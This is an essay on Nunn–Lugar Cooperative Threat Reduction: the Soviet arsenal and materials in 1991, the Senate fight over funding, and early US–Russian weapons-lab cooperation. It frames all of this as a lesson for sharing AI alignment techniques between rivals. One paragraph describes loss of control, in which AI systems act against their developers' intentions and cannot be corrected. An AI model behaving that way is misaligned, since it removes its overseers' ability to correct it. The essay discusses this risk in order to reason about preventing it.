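# Nunn–Lugar, US–Russian laboratory cooperation on nuclear security, and the lessons for sharing AI alignment techniques

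## What was at risk when the Soviet Union broke up

Cooperative Threat Reduction, also called Nunn–Lugar, is a United States programme that from 1991 paid to secure and destroy nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in the former Soviet Union. It is named after its Senate sponsors, Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia, and Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana. Alongside it, scientists from the American nuclear weapons laboratories worked for two decades with the Russians who had designed Soviet weapons during the Cold War. The United States paid to protect the arsenal of its former main enemy because of the state that arsenal was in at the end of 1991.

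In December 1991 the Soviet Union dissolved into fifteen states. According to Siegfried Hecker's *Nuclear cooperation essential* (2016), the West had feared the nuclear might of the Soviet leaders but now feared that Russia was weak and that a new government might lose control of what it had inherited. Hecker had directed Los Alamos, one of the two laboratories that design American nuclear warheads, since 1986.

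### The arsenal and the closed cities

Nobody outside Moscow knew exactly how many nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had. In *The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago* (1992), Robert Norris, an analyst at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimated that about 27,000 were operational. He thought the total could be 30,000 or more, including weapons the military had withdrawn but not yet dismantled. He also estimated where the weapons were. Strategic weapons are carried by long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Tactical weapons, such as nuclear artillery shells, are for the battlefield and are easier to move.

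| State, January 1992 | Strategic | Tactical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 8,750 | 12,000 | 20,750 |
| Ukraine | 1,750 | 2,275 | 4,025 |
| Kazakhstan | 1,400 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Belarus | 100 | 725 | 825 |
| All four | 12,000 | 15,000 | 27,000 |

(The tactical column adds together Norris's separate figures for ground forces, air defence, air force and navy.)

In September 1991 the CIA drew up a secret list of 3,429 strategic warheads outside Russia, with their locations. *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked* (Blanton and Savranskaya, 2016) published the list after it was declassified. Norris's public figures for Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus add up to 3,250, so outsiders knew roughly how many there were. The three states had the weapons on their soil but did not control them. *Nuclear Weapons in Russia* (Woolf, 2004) reports that all the warheads had by then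 been moved to Russia.

The Soviet nuclear weapons industry mined uranium, made plutonium, and designed and assembled warheads. Its core was ten closed cities, all in Russia. Norris took the list of cities from a document that a Japanese newspaper printed in November 1991, which he judged authentic because it matched what he knew from elsewhere. The document put their total population at 755,300. The cities appeared on no maps, a special regiment of the Interior Ministry guarded each one, and their code names came from larger towns 50 to 100 kilometres away. Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists built their first bomb, and Chelyabinsk-70 were the two design laboratories. Three other cities produced plutonium, including Krasnoyarsk-26, where the reactors were 250 metres underground so that they might survive a nuclear strike.

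Norris concluded that the dangers "should not be overstated", since most of the sensitive plants were in one country and the weapons remained under unified control. This was reasonable for the weapons. But he also wrote that very little information was public on how much uranium and plutonium was in storage or how it was guarded, and this stored material turned out to be the larger worry.

### Three things that could get loose

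The fear that a weapon would be stolen or misused drew the most attention. On 15 December 1991 Dick Cheney, then US Secretary of Defense, said on television that if the Soviets had 25,000 to 30,000 weapons and kept control of 99 percent of them, as many as 250 could still be outside their control. This reads more like an illustration than the prediction Blanton and Savranskaya call it, since Cheney had no evidence for the 99 percent figure.

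The nuclear weapons were the best protected part of what the Soviet Union left behind, though much of the evidence for this came from the Soviet military itself. According to the Soviet accounts that Norris collected, all strategic weapons carried a permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorized use, and most tactical weapons were thought to have something similar. The army stored tactical warheads apart from their launchers, under guards who did not belong to the units that would fire them, so a theft would have needed accomplices in both groups.

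Misuse by people with a claim to authority was harder to rule out. During the failed coup of August 1991, when hardliners held the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, outsiders could not tell who controlled the launch codes. Officials later explained that three separate sets, held by the president, the defence minister and the chief of staff, had to agree. The Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress on science, found this less than reassuring because nobody was certain who had been acting in those posts. Still, the most urgent part of the weapons problem eased within months. The agency's *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union* (1994) records that Russia had apparently brought every tactical weapon back to its territory by July 1992.

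Specialists worried more, and for longer, about the theft of nuclear material than about the theft of warheads. Much of the Soviet Union's highly enriched uranium and plutonium was outside weapons, in laboratories, fuel plants, shipyards and storage sites. Unlike a warhead, which has a serial number and usually a coded lock, a can of uranium has no lock, and many Soviet plants had no reliable record of the cans they held.

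The people who worked with nuclear weapons were also a concern. The CIA reportedly estimated that 900,000 held clearances to work with the weapons in some way. Most were soldiers or ordinary employees. The main concern was a smaller group, which Norris puts at about 2,000 people with detailed knowledge of weapons design and 3,000 to 5,000 more who had worked on enriching uranium or producing plutonium. The state had once honoured these specialists and paid them well. In July 1993 the minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, wrote to President Boris Yeltsin that both design laboratories had gone without that month's salaries. Two years later a Russian parliamentarian, in a letter that Blanton and Savranskaya published, described specialists at Arzamas-16 as "driven to desperation". American visitors to one of the design laboratories reported that hospitals lacked basic medicines and anaesthetics.

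The Office of Technology Assessment had no evidence by mid-1994 that hardship had led anyone to leave the former Soviet Union for weapons work. It cited press reports that more than 1,000 Russian scientists and technicians had travelled to China on exchanges and that 300 were based there permanently, but it could not establish how many of them knew anything about warheads or missiles. Sales of knowledge are hard to audit because a scientist who sells it still has it.

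Hecker adds a fourth risk, loose exports, meaning sensitive goods that might cross borders the new states could not yet police. It overlaps with the others because stolen material also has to cross a border to reach a buyer.

### Why material is the hard part of a bomb

A nuclear explosion needs a metal whose atoms split in a fast chain reaction. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain such a reaction. Uranium-235 can, but it makes up less than one percent. The two are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in weight, a process called enrichment. Uranium with at least 20 percent uranium-235 counts as highly enriched and can be used to make a bomb, though weapons designers prefer a much higher share.

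Plutonium instead forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a chemical plant must then extract it from the dangerously radioactive spent fuel. According to Norris, before 1987 the Soviet Union ran as many as 14 reactors to make plutonium and tritium, a gas that boosts the power of warheads, and in 1991 it still had four plants enriching uranium.

Whoever steals finished uranium or plutonium skips the work of producing it. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that a state that got hold of Soviet weapons or material would have a "tremendous head start". It contrasted this with chemical and biological weapons, whose ingredients a buyer could find in many places. A bomb designer who brings no uranium or plutonium can speed up a weapons programme, but his employer must still build the factories to make the material.

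The nuclear material needed for a bomb is small enough to carry. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, estimates that a bomb takes about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, gives these figures. The US Department of Energy has suggested that less may be enough. The audit uses "direct-use" material to mean highly enriched uranium, or plutonium free of strongly radioactive waste, that can go into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor. This material gives off little radiation, and much of it was stored in containers that one or two people could lift.

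The Soviet Union had made up to 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 200 tonnes of plutonium, by GAO's figures. At 25 kilograms of uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium per bomb, that is enough for 48,000 uranium bombs and 25,000 plutonium ones. Four years earlier, Norris had estimated 500 to 700 tonnes of uranium and 145 of plutonium. The two uranium estimates differ by at least 500 tonnes, enough for 20,000 bombs, which is a sign of how little outsiders knew. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) put the amount of material in forms attractive to thieves at about 650 tonnes. Cheney's kind of calculation is much more alarming for this material than for warheads, because a loss of one part in a thousand would be 650 kilograms, enough for some 26 uranium bombs.

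### How the guarding came apart

Soviet nuclear security had generally worked, and Russian officials told GAO they thought this was because the borders were closed, citizens could seldom travel, discipline was severe, and there was no black market where a thief could sell uranium. In the closed cities, the KGB, the Soviet security service, screened and watched the staff. Facilities generally followed a three-person rule, which required two employees and at least one security officer to be present when anyone handled nuclear material.

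The Soviet system focused on people much more than on the nuclear material itself. Plants kept their books to serve the production plan. They used paper ledgers, and they applied standard estimates of how much material stuck in the pipes instead of measuring it. According to American laboratory officials, some managers may have kept material off the books to make up a shortfall against the next month's quota. The Energy Department noted that early American accounting had been much the same. When GAO auditors visited a reactor institute at Obninsk in March 1995, the staff were still counting 70,000 to 80,000 small fuel disks containing uranium and plutonium, and had no exact total. In Kazakhstan, officials found enough highly enriched uranium for more than two dozen weapons, left over from a naval reactor project that had ended years before.

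Soviet nuclear sites had relied on the police state's surveillance of the whole society to prevent theft, whereas American sites had each built their own defences. Security weaknesses at the Soviet sites did not matter greatly until the borders opened, the security service lost much of its control, and inflation eroded the wages of staff with access to nuclear material. An official at one large weapons site told GAO that his workers had gone months without pay, and that businesspeople and outside labourers were entering the closed city without anyone having background information on them. He said no nuclear material had disappeared there, but platinum and gold had. At sites that could not pay for basic utilities, power cuts disabled alarms and surveillance cameras, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a policy group in Washington. The US embassy in Moscow reported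 "holes in the fence" in a cable of November 1994.

Estimates of the number of nuclear sites that needed attention ranged from 80 to 100, and one US official thought there might be 35 more. In 1996 GAO had no direct evidence of a black market in nuclear material in the former Soviet states, though police had by then seized stolen nuclear material in Russia and Europe.

In his *Epilogue* to *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), a collection of accounts by Russian and American scientists, Hecker argues that heads of state could manage the risk of nuclear war between them, but that managing the risk of theft also required the institute directors and individual workers, who knew where the material was and how someone might take it.

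### Who ran what, and when

The Defense Department ran Cooperative Threat Reduction, which mainly helped the four states to move and store weapons and to destroy missiles and launchers. The Energy Department, which owns the American weapons laboratories, ran material protection, control and accounting, which meant guarding nuclear material, limiting who can reach it, and measuring how much there is. The Defense Department's programme partly funded this work until 1996. Also under the Energy Department, American and Russian weapons laboratories arranged and carried out work directly with each other from 1992, which was known as lab-to-lab cooperation. It covered only science at first, and from 1994 it also covered protecting nuclear material. The State Department and the Energy Department also ran programmes to give weapons scientists civilian work.

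The dates below for the laboratories come from Hecker, and most of the dates for later agreements come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022).

- 1986: Hecker becomes director of Los Alamos, shortly after Gorbachev takes over the Soviet leadership and begins his approach to Washington.
- 1988: American and Soviet scientists monitor nuclear tests at each other's test sites, in the Joint Verification Experiment.
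- August 1991: the hardliners' coup in Moscow fails.
- December 1991: the Nunn–Lugar law takes effect on the 12th, and by the end of the month the Soviet Union has ceased to exist.
- February 1992: the directors of the Russian and American weapons design laboratories visit each other's sites.
- 17 June 1992: Presidents George H.W. Bush and Yeltsin sign the umbrella agreement, which sets the legal terms for Cooperative Threat Reduction in Russia; the day comes from Budjeryn (2017), in *Sen. Sam Nunn*.
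- April 1994: the Energy Department starts its lab-to-lab programme for protecting material.
- June 1996: the American, Russian and Ukrainian defence ministers plant sunflowers at a dismantled missile silo near Pervomaysk in Ukraine.
- 2004 and 2008: Congress allows the programme to work outside the former Soviet Union, first as an exception and then as a rule.
- October 2012: Russia declines to renew the umbrella agreement, and in June 2013 a narrower arrangement replaces it.
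- November 2013: the last shipment of uranium from Soviet warheads leaves for the United States, where power stations use it as fuel, as the National Security Archive (2013) noted.
- 2014: Russia annexes Crimea, and both governments stop authorizing meetings between their weapons scientists.
- February 2015: with Russia having ended the joint security work, Washington must take Moscow's word that it still pays to guard its sites, in the account of Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015).
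- October 2016: the two countries' agreements on disposing of plutonium and on nuclear research lapse into suspension.
- 2022: Russia invades Ukraine, at a time when American law already restricts any return to cooperation inside Russia.

People now compare this history with artificial intelligence because the United States and China are rivals in building it, and both would suffer from a loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and nobody can reliably correct them. The comparison raises the question of whether one rival could safely share alignment techniques with the other, as American scientists once helped Russian ones guard plutonium. Alignment techniques are methods for making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, or for testing whether it does.

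## Persuading Congress to pay a former enemy

Congress had to approve any American money to help control Soviet weapons, and in the autumn of 1991 many members did not want voters to see them sending money to Moscow. Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist who helped draft the eventual law, was Secretary of Defense by its 25th anniversary, when he recalled that the country had "spent half a century bringing the Soviet Union to its knees" and that funding the same people to control their weapons had seemed paradoxical to many, according to the Department of War's *Carter* (2016). A $1 billion proposal collapsed in November without a floor vote, but the Senate passed a $500 million one by 86 votes to 8 on 25 November.

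### Why the Nunn–Aspin plan failed

Les Aspin, a Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, wanted to move $1 billion from the defence budget into emergency humanitarian aid, because he thought a hungry winter could bring chaos to a country with 30,000 nuclear weapons. Newman (2001), in *The United States Congress and the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, traces the plan to August 1991, just after the Moscow coup failed. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate's armed services committee, flew to Moscow in September, met Gorbachev soon after his release from house arrest, and came home alarmed about the weapons. The two men merged their ideas into one proposal that covered food and medicine, help with moving and dismantling weapons, the conversion of arms factories, environmental cleanup, and housing for discharged missile officers.

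They added it to the annual defence bill while a joint committee was reconciling the House and Senate versions. Neither chamber had debated it, and members complained that nobody had consulted them. The United States was also in a recession. Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, said he was outraged that the first billion dollars saved by the end of the Cold War would go to the Soviet Union. Alfonse D'Amato, a New York Republican, accused the sponsors of playing Santa Claus. On 30 October the House had voted down the ordinary foreign aid bill by 262 to 159.

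In early November, Harris Wofford, a Democrat who campaigned on neglected problems at home, won a Senate seat in Pennsylvania against Richard Thornburgh, a former attorney general and the clear favourite. President Bush faced re-election a year later with a strong record abroad and a weak economy, and his advisers could see that a new aid programme for Moscow would look like further neglect of problems at home.

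The White House did not defend the plan. Aspin said that senior officials, including Defense Secretary Cheney, had worked closely with Congress on the drafting, yet Cheney publicly called the proposal foolish. Bush warned against cutting into the muscle of American defence to help somebody "when the needs aren't clear". The administration offered, at most, not to oppose the transfer if the president could decide whether to use it. About eighteen months later, Aspin explained the administration's coolness by saying it had played no part in writing the law. He may have meant the later bill, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

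Nunn and Aspin withdrew the proposal for fear that opponents would use it to talk the whole defence bill to death in the Senate.

### What changed by 25 November

Within days, Soviet visitors were describing the problem to senators in person. Mikhailov, the future minister of atomic energy, told a group of them that Moscow had to destroy 15,000 warheads, "plus or minus 5,000", and had neither the money nor the facilities to do it. The margin of error seems to have impressed them as much as the total. Newman adds that senators had been hearing a reassuring account from the Soviet government and a more alarming one from its military, and believed the military because officers seldom exaggerate their own failings. That is a fair inference, although people asking for money have a reason to sound desperate.

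*Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study that Carter wrote with Kurt Campbell, Steven Miller and Charles Zraket at Harvard, examined what would happen to control of the Soviet nuclear arsenal if the state fell apart. The Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, had helped pay for the research. On 19 November its president, David Hamburg, brought Carter to Nunn's office to brief Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter and the senators' aides then went to Lugar's office and drafted a bill. On 21 November Carter gave the same briefing to 16 senators at breakfast, and the Senate voted four days later.

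The proposal itself was also different.

| | Nunn–Aspin | Nunn–Lugar |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats | A Democrat and a Republican |
| Amount | $1 billion | Up to $500 million, later $400 million |
| Purpose | Humanitarian aid, weapons work, factory conversion, housing, cleanup | Destroying, moving, storing and guarding weapons, and preventing their spread |
| Route | Added in a joint committee | Debated and voted on by the full Senate |
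| Outcome | Withdrawn | Passed, 86 to 8 |

Connie Mack, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the new version, told the Senate that dropping the humanitarian aid and the retraining of soldiers had made it workable. The Senate passed the humanitarian part 87 to 7 as a separate amendment, which provided up to $200 million to fly in emergency food and medicine. Separating the two measures let senators explain the weapons money as defence spending.

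The sponsors also improved their chances by attaching the amendment to a bill that the administration wanted, which let the United States give surplus tanks to its allies instead of destroying them under a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Robert Byrd, the West Virginia Democrat who chaired the committee that controls spending, objected that the amendment's wording reserved defence money without going through his committee, so Nunn changed it. Byrd then told his constituents, in the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), that he had voted against foreign aid for years and did not regard this as foreign aid.

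Democrats had been attacking Bush for helping foreigners while Americans suffered. The Republican leader, Bob Dole, said it would be unfair to criticize the president for spending the money once the Senate had voted heavily in favour of it, and Al Gore, a Democrat from Tennessee, agreed. The large majority therefore gave both parties a reason not to campaign against each other over the amendment, which a narrow win could not have done. Leahy, D'Amato and Wofford all voted yes, though Wofford had just won his seat by promising to look after Americans first. All eight votes against came from Republicans.

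Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a review of what charitable foundations contributed to the law, concludes that Nunn was already worried and might have passed something similar without the Harvard study, but probably not before the Soviet Union broke up. This seems right, though some of the evidence is weak. Soskis suggests that the failed Nunn–Aspin plan can serve as a kind of scientific control, because it proposed similar ideas a few weeks earlier, before the study arrived. It is a poor control, because the co-sponsor, price, contents, procedure and flow of Soviet visitors also changed. Soskis also writes that several senators who had voted against Nunn–Aspin switched sides, but that plan never reached the Senate floor. A dissertation he draws on, by Sara Kutchesfahani, gives most of the credit for the sense of crisis to the Soviet visitors.

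Soskis left open how much of the study went into the law, but at least part of it did. The amendment's opening findings list three dangers in nearly the words Nunn used when he read the study's main conclusion to the Senate. Lugar repeated these dangers to the senators before they voted to add the findings to the bill.

### The argument from fear

The case that Nunn, Lugar and their allies made on the floor ran roughly as follows.

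1. The state that controls the weapons is breaking up. Carter's later version of this point was that command and control is made of people, so it cannot stay sound while the society around it falls apart.
2. The breakup creates the Harvard study's three dangers: an unsafe division of the weapons among new states, the theft, sale or use of a weapon or its parts, and the spread of weapons or know-how to other countries.
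3. The threat of retaliation, which had restrained the Soviet leadership for forty years, offers little protection against a thief or a smuggler.
4. Moscow wants to destroy thousands of weapons and cannot do it quickly alone. Joe Biden, a Delaware Democrat, reported that an aide to Gorbachev had put the time needed to dismantle the arsenal at 40 years.
5. American help is cheap. The ceiling of $500 million was about 0.17 percent of a $291 billion defence budget.

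Nunn presented the payments as self-defence. He called his amendment "SDI up close", after the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to shoot down missiles in flight that was then receiving $4 billion a year. The amendment would destroy some of the same weapons on the ground. He also compared it to a television advertisement in which a mechanic offers the customer an oil filter now or an engine repair later. At a hearing in September, Claiborne Pell, a Rhode Island Democrat, had suggested that the two countries exchange target lists, because any politician would take notice on learning that his home town was on one, but nobody seems to have acted on this.

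The danger that the new republics would try to keep the weapons was the least certain part of the argument. In September Jack Matlock, until recently the US ambassador in Moscow, had testified that no republic except Russia had shown any interest in having them. Theft and sale could happen whatever any government intended, and the loss of nuclear material was the larger worry. But the debate was mostly about warheads. The amendment covered destroying weapons, guarding them in connection with their destruction, and setting up safeguards against their spread. Only the last clearly covered the tonnes of uranium and plutonium that had never been in a warhead.

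Bush's complaint that the needs were unclear also had some basis. According to a 1996 critique of the programme by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Carter was still urging the administration in January 1992 to develop a plan. He proposed five stages, starting with an inventory of the weapons and ending with the cleanup of nuclear facilities. Congress had already approved the money. The sponsors argued that waiting for a plan would mean waiting until Congress returned in the new year. Nunn told the Senate that he did not want to learn at the same time that Soviet arms factories were idle and that nuclear scientists were going to Libya.

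### The conditions

The Senate's text did not let the president help a state until he had certified to Congress that its government was committed to all of the following:

- spending a substantial amount of its own resources on dismantling or destroying the weapons;
- giving up any military modernization beyond its legitimate defence needs, and not replacing the weapons it destroyed;
- not using uranium, plutonium or other components from destroyed weapons in new ones;
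- helping the United States verify the destruction;
- complying with all relevant arms control agreements;
- respecting human rights, including the rights of minorities.

Jesse Helms, a conservative from North Carolina, suggested the condition on verification and became a co-sponsor, though he was absent for the vote. The president also had to notify Congress 15 days before committing any money and report on the spending every quarter. The work was to use American technology and technicians as far as feasible. The money could come only from the Defense Department's operations and maintenance or working capital accounts, and not from anything the Secretary of Defense considered essential to military readiness.

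Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, questioned the sponsors about these conditions for most of an hour. He asked who would decide what "substantial" meant, and Lugar answered that the president would. Nunn said he would look for a significant cut in Soviet weapons production, which was a sensible goal but did not answer a question about money for dismantling. Wallop also noticed that the sentence on modernization could be read to mean that America might pay for replacement weapons, and Nunn rewrote it on the spot.

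His hardest question concerned the word "committed". A presidential report that February had found the Soviet Union in violation of two arms control treaties, including the ban on biological weapons. The president could not honestly certify Moscow if commitment meant compliance, and the condition would not stop anything if it meant only a promise. Nunn replied that the president would have to judge, and added that a new republic that discovered a secret biological plant on its soil might want American help to get rid of it. Biden would have dropped the whole list because he thought the United States should take any chance to dismantle Soviet weapons, whatever else Moscow was doing.

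### Money that frees other money

Wallop's main objection was that money is fungible. Soviet factories were still building new strategic weapons. If Washington paid to scrap old ones, Moscow could spend what it saved on the new ones, and American taxpayers would be subsidizing a threat to themselves.

This is right only to the extent that Moscow would have spent its own money on dismantling weapons without help. Suppose it would have spent $50 million a year, and the United States then provides $400 million. At most $50 million becomes free for other uses, and the remaining $350 million pays for work that would not otherwise have happened that year. Lugar conceded that the Soviets or their successors might eventually have paid for the job themselves, but said that the United States was buying speed, which was worth having because the danger was greatest in the next few years.

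Hiring American contractors, which Lugar also mentioned, makes it harder for an official in Moscow to pocket the money. It does not answer the objection, because a government that receives a free service can still cancel its own spending on that service. Requiring a recipient to invest its own resources was a better answer in principle. But it was hard to reconcile with the claim that these governments had no resources, which may be why neither sponsor would specify an amount.

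Wallop proposed instead that the United States acquire the nuclear material from the weapons and take it out of the country. The later American purchase of uranium from Soviet warheads came close to this. Buying the material removes it for good but gives the seller cash to spend as it likes, so by Wallop's own reasoning a purchase would have been harder to defend than a delivery of equipment.

The Cato Institute revived the objection in its 1996 paper, arguing that the aid had eased the Russian military's budget problems and so freed resources for the war in Chechnya and for new weapons, and that Congress should end the funding. It also said that the programme had so far done very little, which might be a blessing because it had not had the chance to waste much money. These claims conflict, since a programme that has delivered little cannot have freed much. The argument about freed resources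 is stronger for some projects than for others. Russia owed housing to the officers it was discharging, so American money for their housing could plausibly replace Russian money. But a government months behind on its bomb designers' wages is less likely to have paid for new security fences itself.

### Paying for someone else's neglect

The other worry was moral hazard. A government that expects its rival to pay for guarding or scrapping its weapons has less reason to pay for this itself, and may learn that a frightening arsenal in poor repair brings in money. Robert Smith, a New Hampshire Republican who voted no, said that if the Soviet Union needed money to clean up its environment and reform its military, it should stop making missiles. Wallop asked why Moscow was not paying the Americans for the service.

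Biden replied by comparing the situation to one in which a man is pointing a gun at your head and does not know how to unload it. You could show him how, but you refuse because he broke a promise to get rid of the dynamite in his garage. The comparison is a good argument against withholding help as punishment, but a weaker answer to the worry about incentives, because the man may come back next year with another gun and expect the same help.

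Lugar gave a better reply. He said that leaders of the Soviet Union and its republics now saw the weapons as a greater threat to themselves than to any outside enemy. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, said much the same about the Soviet public. If they were right, Moscow already had reasons to look after its weapons, and American aid was unlikely to make it careless. But this also strengthens the objection about fungible money, because a government afraid of its own arsenal is more likely to have paid for the work anyway. The sponsors needed Moscow to be willing to do the work but too poor or disorganized to do it without help. Both were true in the winter of 1991, but poverty became a weaker justification each year as Russia recovered.

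### The yearly fight over money

The House approved the measure by voice vote, and Bush signed it in December. The sponsors had little support among the members who allocate money, and they cut the $500 million to $400 million. Newman notes that only two of the many senators Nunn and Lugar later thanked for their help sat on the appropriations committee. Leahy and D'Amato both sat on it.

For the first year, the law only allowed the Defense Department to transfer money from its existing budget, so each dollar for Russia was money another office expected to use. Congress approved another $400 million in each of the next three years, according to *The Nunn-Lugar program: No time to pull the plug* (*Arms Control Today*, 1995). That brought the total spending authority to $1.6 billion over four years, although actual spending was far lower.

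The programme's purpose widened again at the same time. By 1995 it included the conversion of arms factories, environmental restoration, contacts between the two militaries, and housing for former missile officers. The sponsors had cut most of these in November 1991 to win votes, and critics such as Cato found them the easiest to attack. Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in November 1994, and for 1996 the new majority cut the Defense Department's programme to about $300 million but did not abolish it. By 2002 funding was back at $400 million, which after inflation was worth about a fifth less than the first year's money.

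The certification rule caused its worst trouble in the same year. President George W. Bush's administration declined to certify that Russia was committed to its agreements on chemical and biological weapons, so new projects in Russia stopped for several months until Congress allowed the president to waive the conditions. Wallop had predicted that presidents would treat the wording as a matter of convenience, and for a decade they had certified Russia despite such doubts. When an administration finally applied the condition strictly, it immediately held up work that protected Americans, much as Biden had feared. Congress repealed the conditions in 2007.

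The programme's scope grew as its conditions were lifted. Its first job outside the former Soviet Union, in 2004, was to help Albania destroy newly found chemical weapons. By 2010, according to *History of the Nunn-Lugar Program*, a page from Lugar's Senate office, the Defense Department could spend up to a tenth of the programme's annual funds regardless of any other law. It could also accept contributions from foreign governments.

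## Bringing the weapons scientists together

In August 1993, about twenty months after Congress approved the first Nunn–Lugar money, Steve Younger, a Los Alamos physicist, flew to Russia because the Russians had postponed a joint experiment. Vladimir Belugin, the director of Arzamas-16, took him aside and complained that the United States had made many promises and paid nothing. The two laboratories carried out the experiment the next month, under contracts that Los Alamos paid for from its own research budget. The main early account of how they came to work together is *Side-by-Side as Equals* (*Los Alamos Science*, 1996), a round table of eleven people from Los Alamos.

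### Rivals who read each other's papers

Scientists at the Soviet weapons institutes began publishing openly on shock waves and high pressures in the late 1950s. John Shaner, who worked on the same problems at Los Alamos, recalled that the two groups cited each other's papers and had a good idea of the quality of each other's work long before they met. He first met the Soviet scientists in 1987 at a conference in Kiev, where Evgenii Avrorin, a hydrogen bomb designer from Chelyabinsk-70, chaired a session. A Russian friend told Shaner that Avrorin could not have attended six months earlier.

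The friendship that mattered most was between Max Fowler of Los Alamos and Alexander Pavlovskii of Arzamas-16. Both made extremely strong magnetic fields by flux compression, in which an explosion crushes a metal tube with a magnetic field inside it. The field strength multiplied by the tube's cross-sectional area stays roughly constant, so the field grows as the tube shrinks. Ideally, crushing the tube to a tenth of its original radius makes the field a hundred times stronger. In 1960 Fowler's group reported fields of 10 to 15 megagauss (million gauss). The Earth's field is about half a gauss. The Americans hoped to use such fields to start controlled fusion, and assumed the Soviets did too.

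Pavlovskii was an author of four of the eight Soviet abstracts for the first Megagauss conference, in 1965, but Moscow kept him at home then and again in 1979. Like every Soviet nuclear scientist at the time, he had to claim that he worked at the Kurchatov Institute, a civilian reactor laboratory in Moscow. He and Fowler finally met in Novosibirsk in 1982. At the next conference, Pavlovskii put awkward questions to an American speaker until Fowler admitted that Los Alamos had copied one of Pavlovskii's generators for the US Air Force. Fowler said he enjoyed these conversations even though each man was trying to get information out of the other. Pavlovskii later asked why the Americans had not just ordered a generator, and in June 1989 the Soviets offered to sell them one.

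### The Joint Verification Experiment

US and Soviet weapons scientists first worked together officially on measuring the power of nuclear explosions. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not ratified it, and about 160 accusations of cheating were on file in Geneva. Each country estimated the power of the other's tests from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away. In 1984 President Reagan proposed that each side instead take measurements at the other's test site, using a method called CORRTEX that Los Alamos had worked on since 1975.

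1. A crew drills a second hole near the one that holds the bomb and lowers a cable into it.
2. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable from the end nearest the blast.
3. Instruments at the surface send electrical pulses down the cable and time the echo from the crushed end. The shrinking length of cable shows how far the shock has travelled at each moment.
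4. Scientists test rock from the site to learn how it responds to shock, build a mathematical model of it, and find the explosive power that would produce the shock they recorded.

The last step relies on a scaling rule. In the same rock, a bomb eight times as powerful produces the same shock at twice the distance and after twice the time, because distance and time both grow with the cube root of the power.

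The Soviets argued for seismic methods through a year and a half of talks in Geneva. In 1987 the two governments agreed to try the cable method on one test in each country, and in January 1988 a delegation of twenty became the first Americans to visit a Soviet test site. The American test, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada that August, and the Soviet one, Shagan, in Kazakhstan in September. The two sides' results agreed well both times. In *Doomed to Cooperate*, an interview for the laboratory's magazine, Hecker told Phippen (2020) that he had worried about a bomb going off at 200 kilotons, over the limit, and even more about one failing to go off in front of the Soviets.

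Mikhailov, the future minister of atomic energy, led the Soviet technical group. At the time he directed a Moscow institute that made instruments for nuclear tests, and he shipped two of its oscilloscopes to Nevada although the agreement did not allow their use. They were fast enough to record secret details of the bomb's performance. Don Eilers, the American scientific team leader, thought Mikhailov only wanted to show that Soviet technology was good. Mikhailov told Eilers that he had once sat on a committee that chose American cities as targets, and that the job would be harder now that he could put faces to them.

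The measuring cables could also have picked up secret information about the bombs, so engineers from both countries designed devices to block it. Negotiations on such details lasted until May 1990, and the treaty came into force that year. This was an early case of the two sides agreeing on how to measure one thing at a weapons site without revealing others.

### Offers without an answer

During the 1988 tests, Vadim Simonenko of Chelyabinsk-70 told Hecker that the two countries should do joint science experiments instead of joint verification experiments. Pavlovskii wrote to Fowler in 1989 that it was "high time to think about a joint program", but Fowler had no way to respond. In August 1990, Avrorin gave Shaner and three visitors from Livermore, the other American design laboratory, a list of 13 possible topics. In October, Mikhailov took Eilers and other treaty negotiators to Arzamas-16,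 which no American weapons scientist had visited before. In September 1991, a month after the coup, two of Pavlovskii's colleagues delivered a fusion proposal that Belugin had already signed, with blank spaces for American signatures.

American officials were slower. Hecker admitted that his side took a long time to get out of "the intelligence mode", in which it assumed the Russians wanted contact only to spy. The president's National Security Council demanded a plan for future visits. Shaner wrote one in December 1990 that began with an exchange of laboratory directors, and Hecker sent it in. Washington was busy with the Gulf War and did not reply for about nine months.

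Joe Pilat, a nonproliferation specialist at the round table, warned his colleagues against interpreting these years in the light of what came later. He thought Soviet scientists had worked largely within a narrow government agenda, and that real change at government level began only with the failed coup and the Soviet collapse. The dates partly support him. Three years of friendly contact and at least five offers did not produce a single joint project. But once American officials wanted to work with the institutes, they went from asking the question to drafting a list of joint work in only 75 days, because they could rely on people who already knew each other.

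### The directors' exchange and the approvals

On 16 December 1991 James Watkins, the Secretary of Energy, asked his laboratory directors what could keep Soviet weapons scientists from leaving for countries such as Iran or Iraq. Hecker suggested asking the directors of the Soviet institutes, and Watkins told him to do it. Belugin and Vladimir Nechai, the director of Chelyabinsk-70, came to Livermore and Los Alamos in mid-February 1992. Hecker found much of the visit formal and even suspicious. Later that month he and John Nuckolls, the director of Livermore, went to Russia, where their hosts were much warmer.

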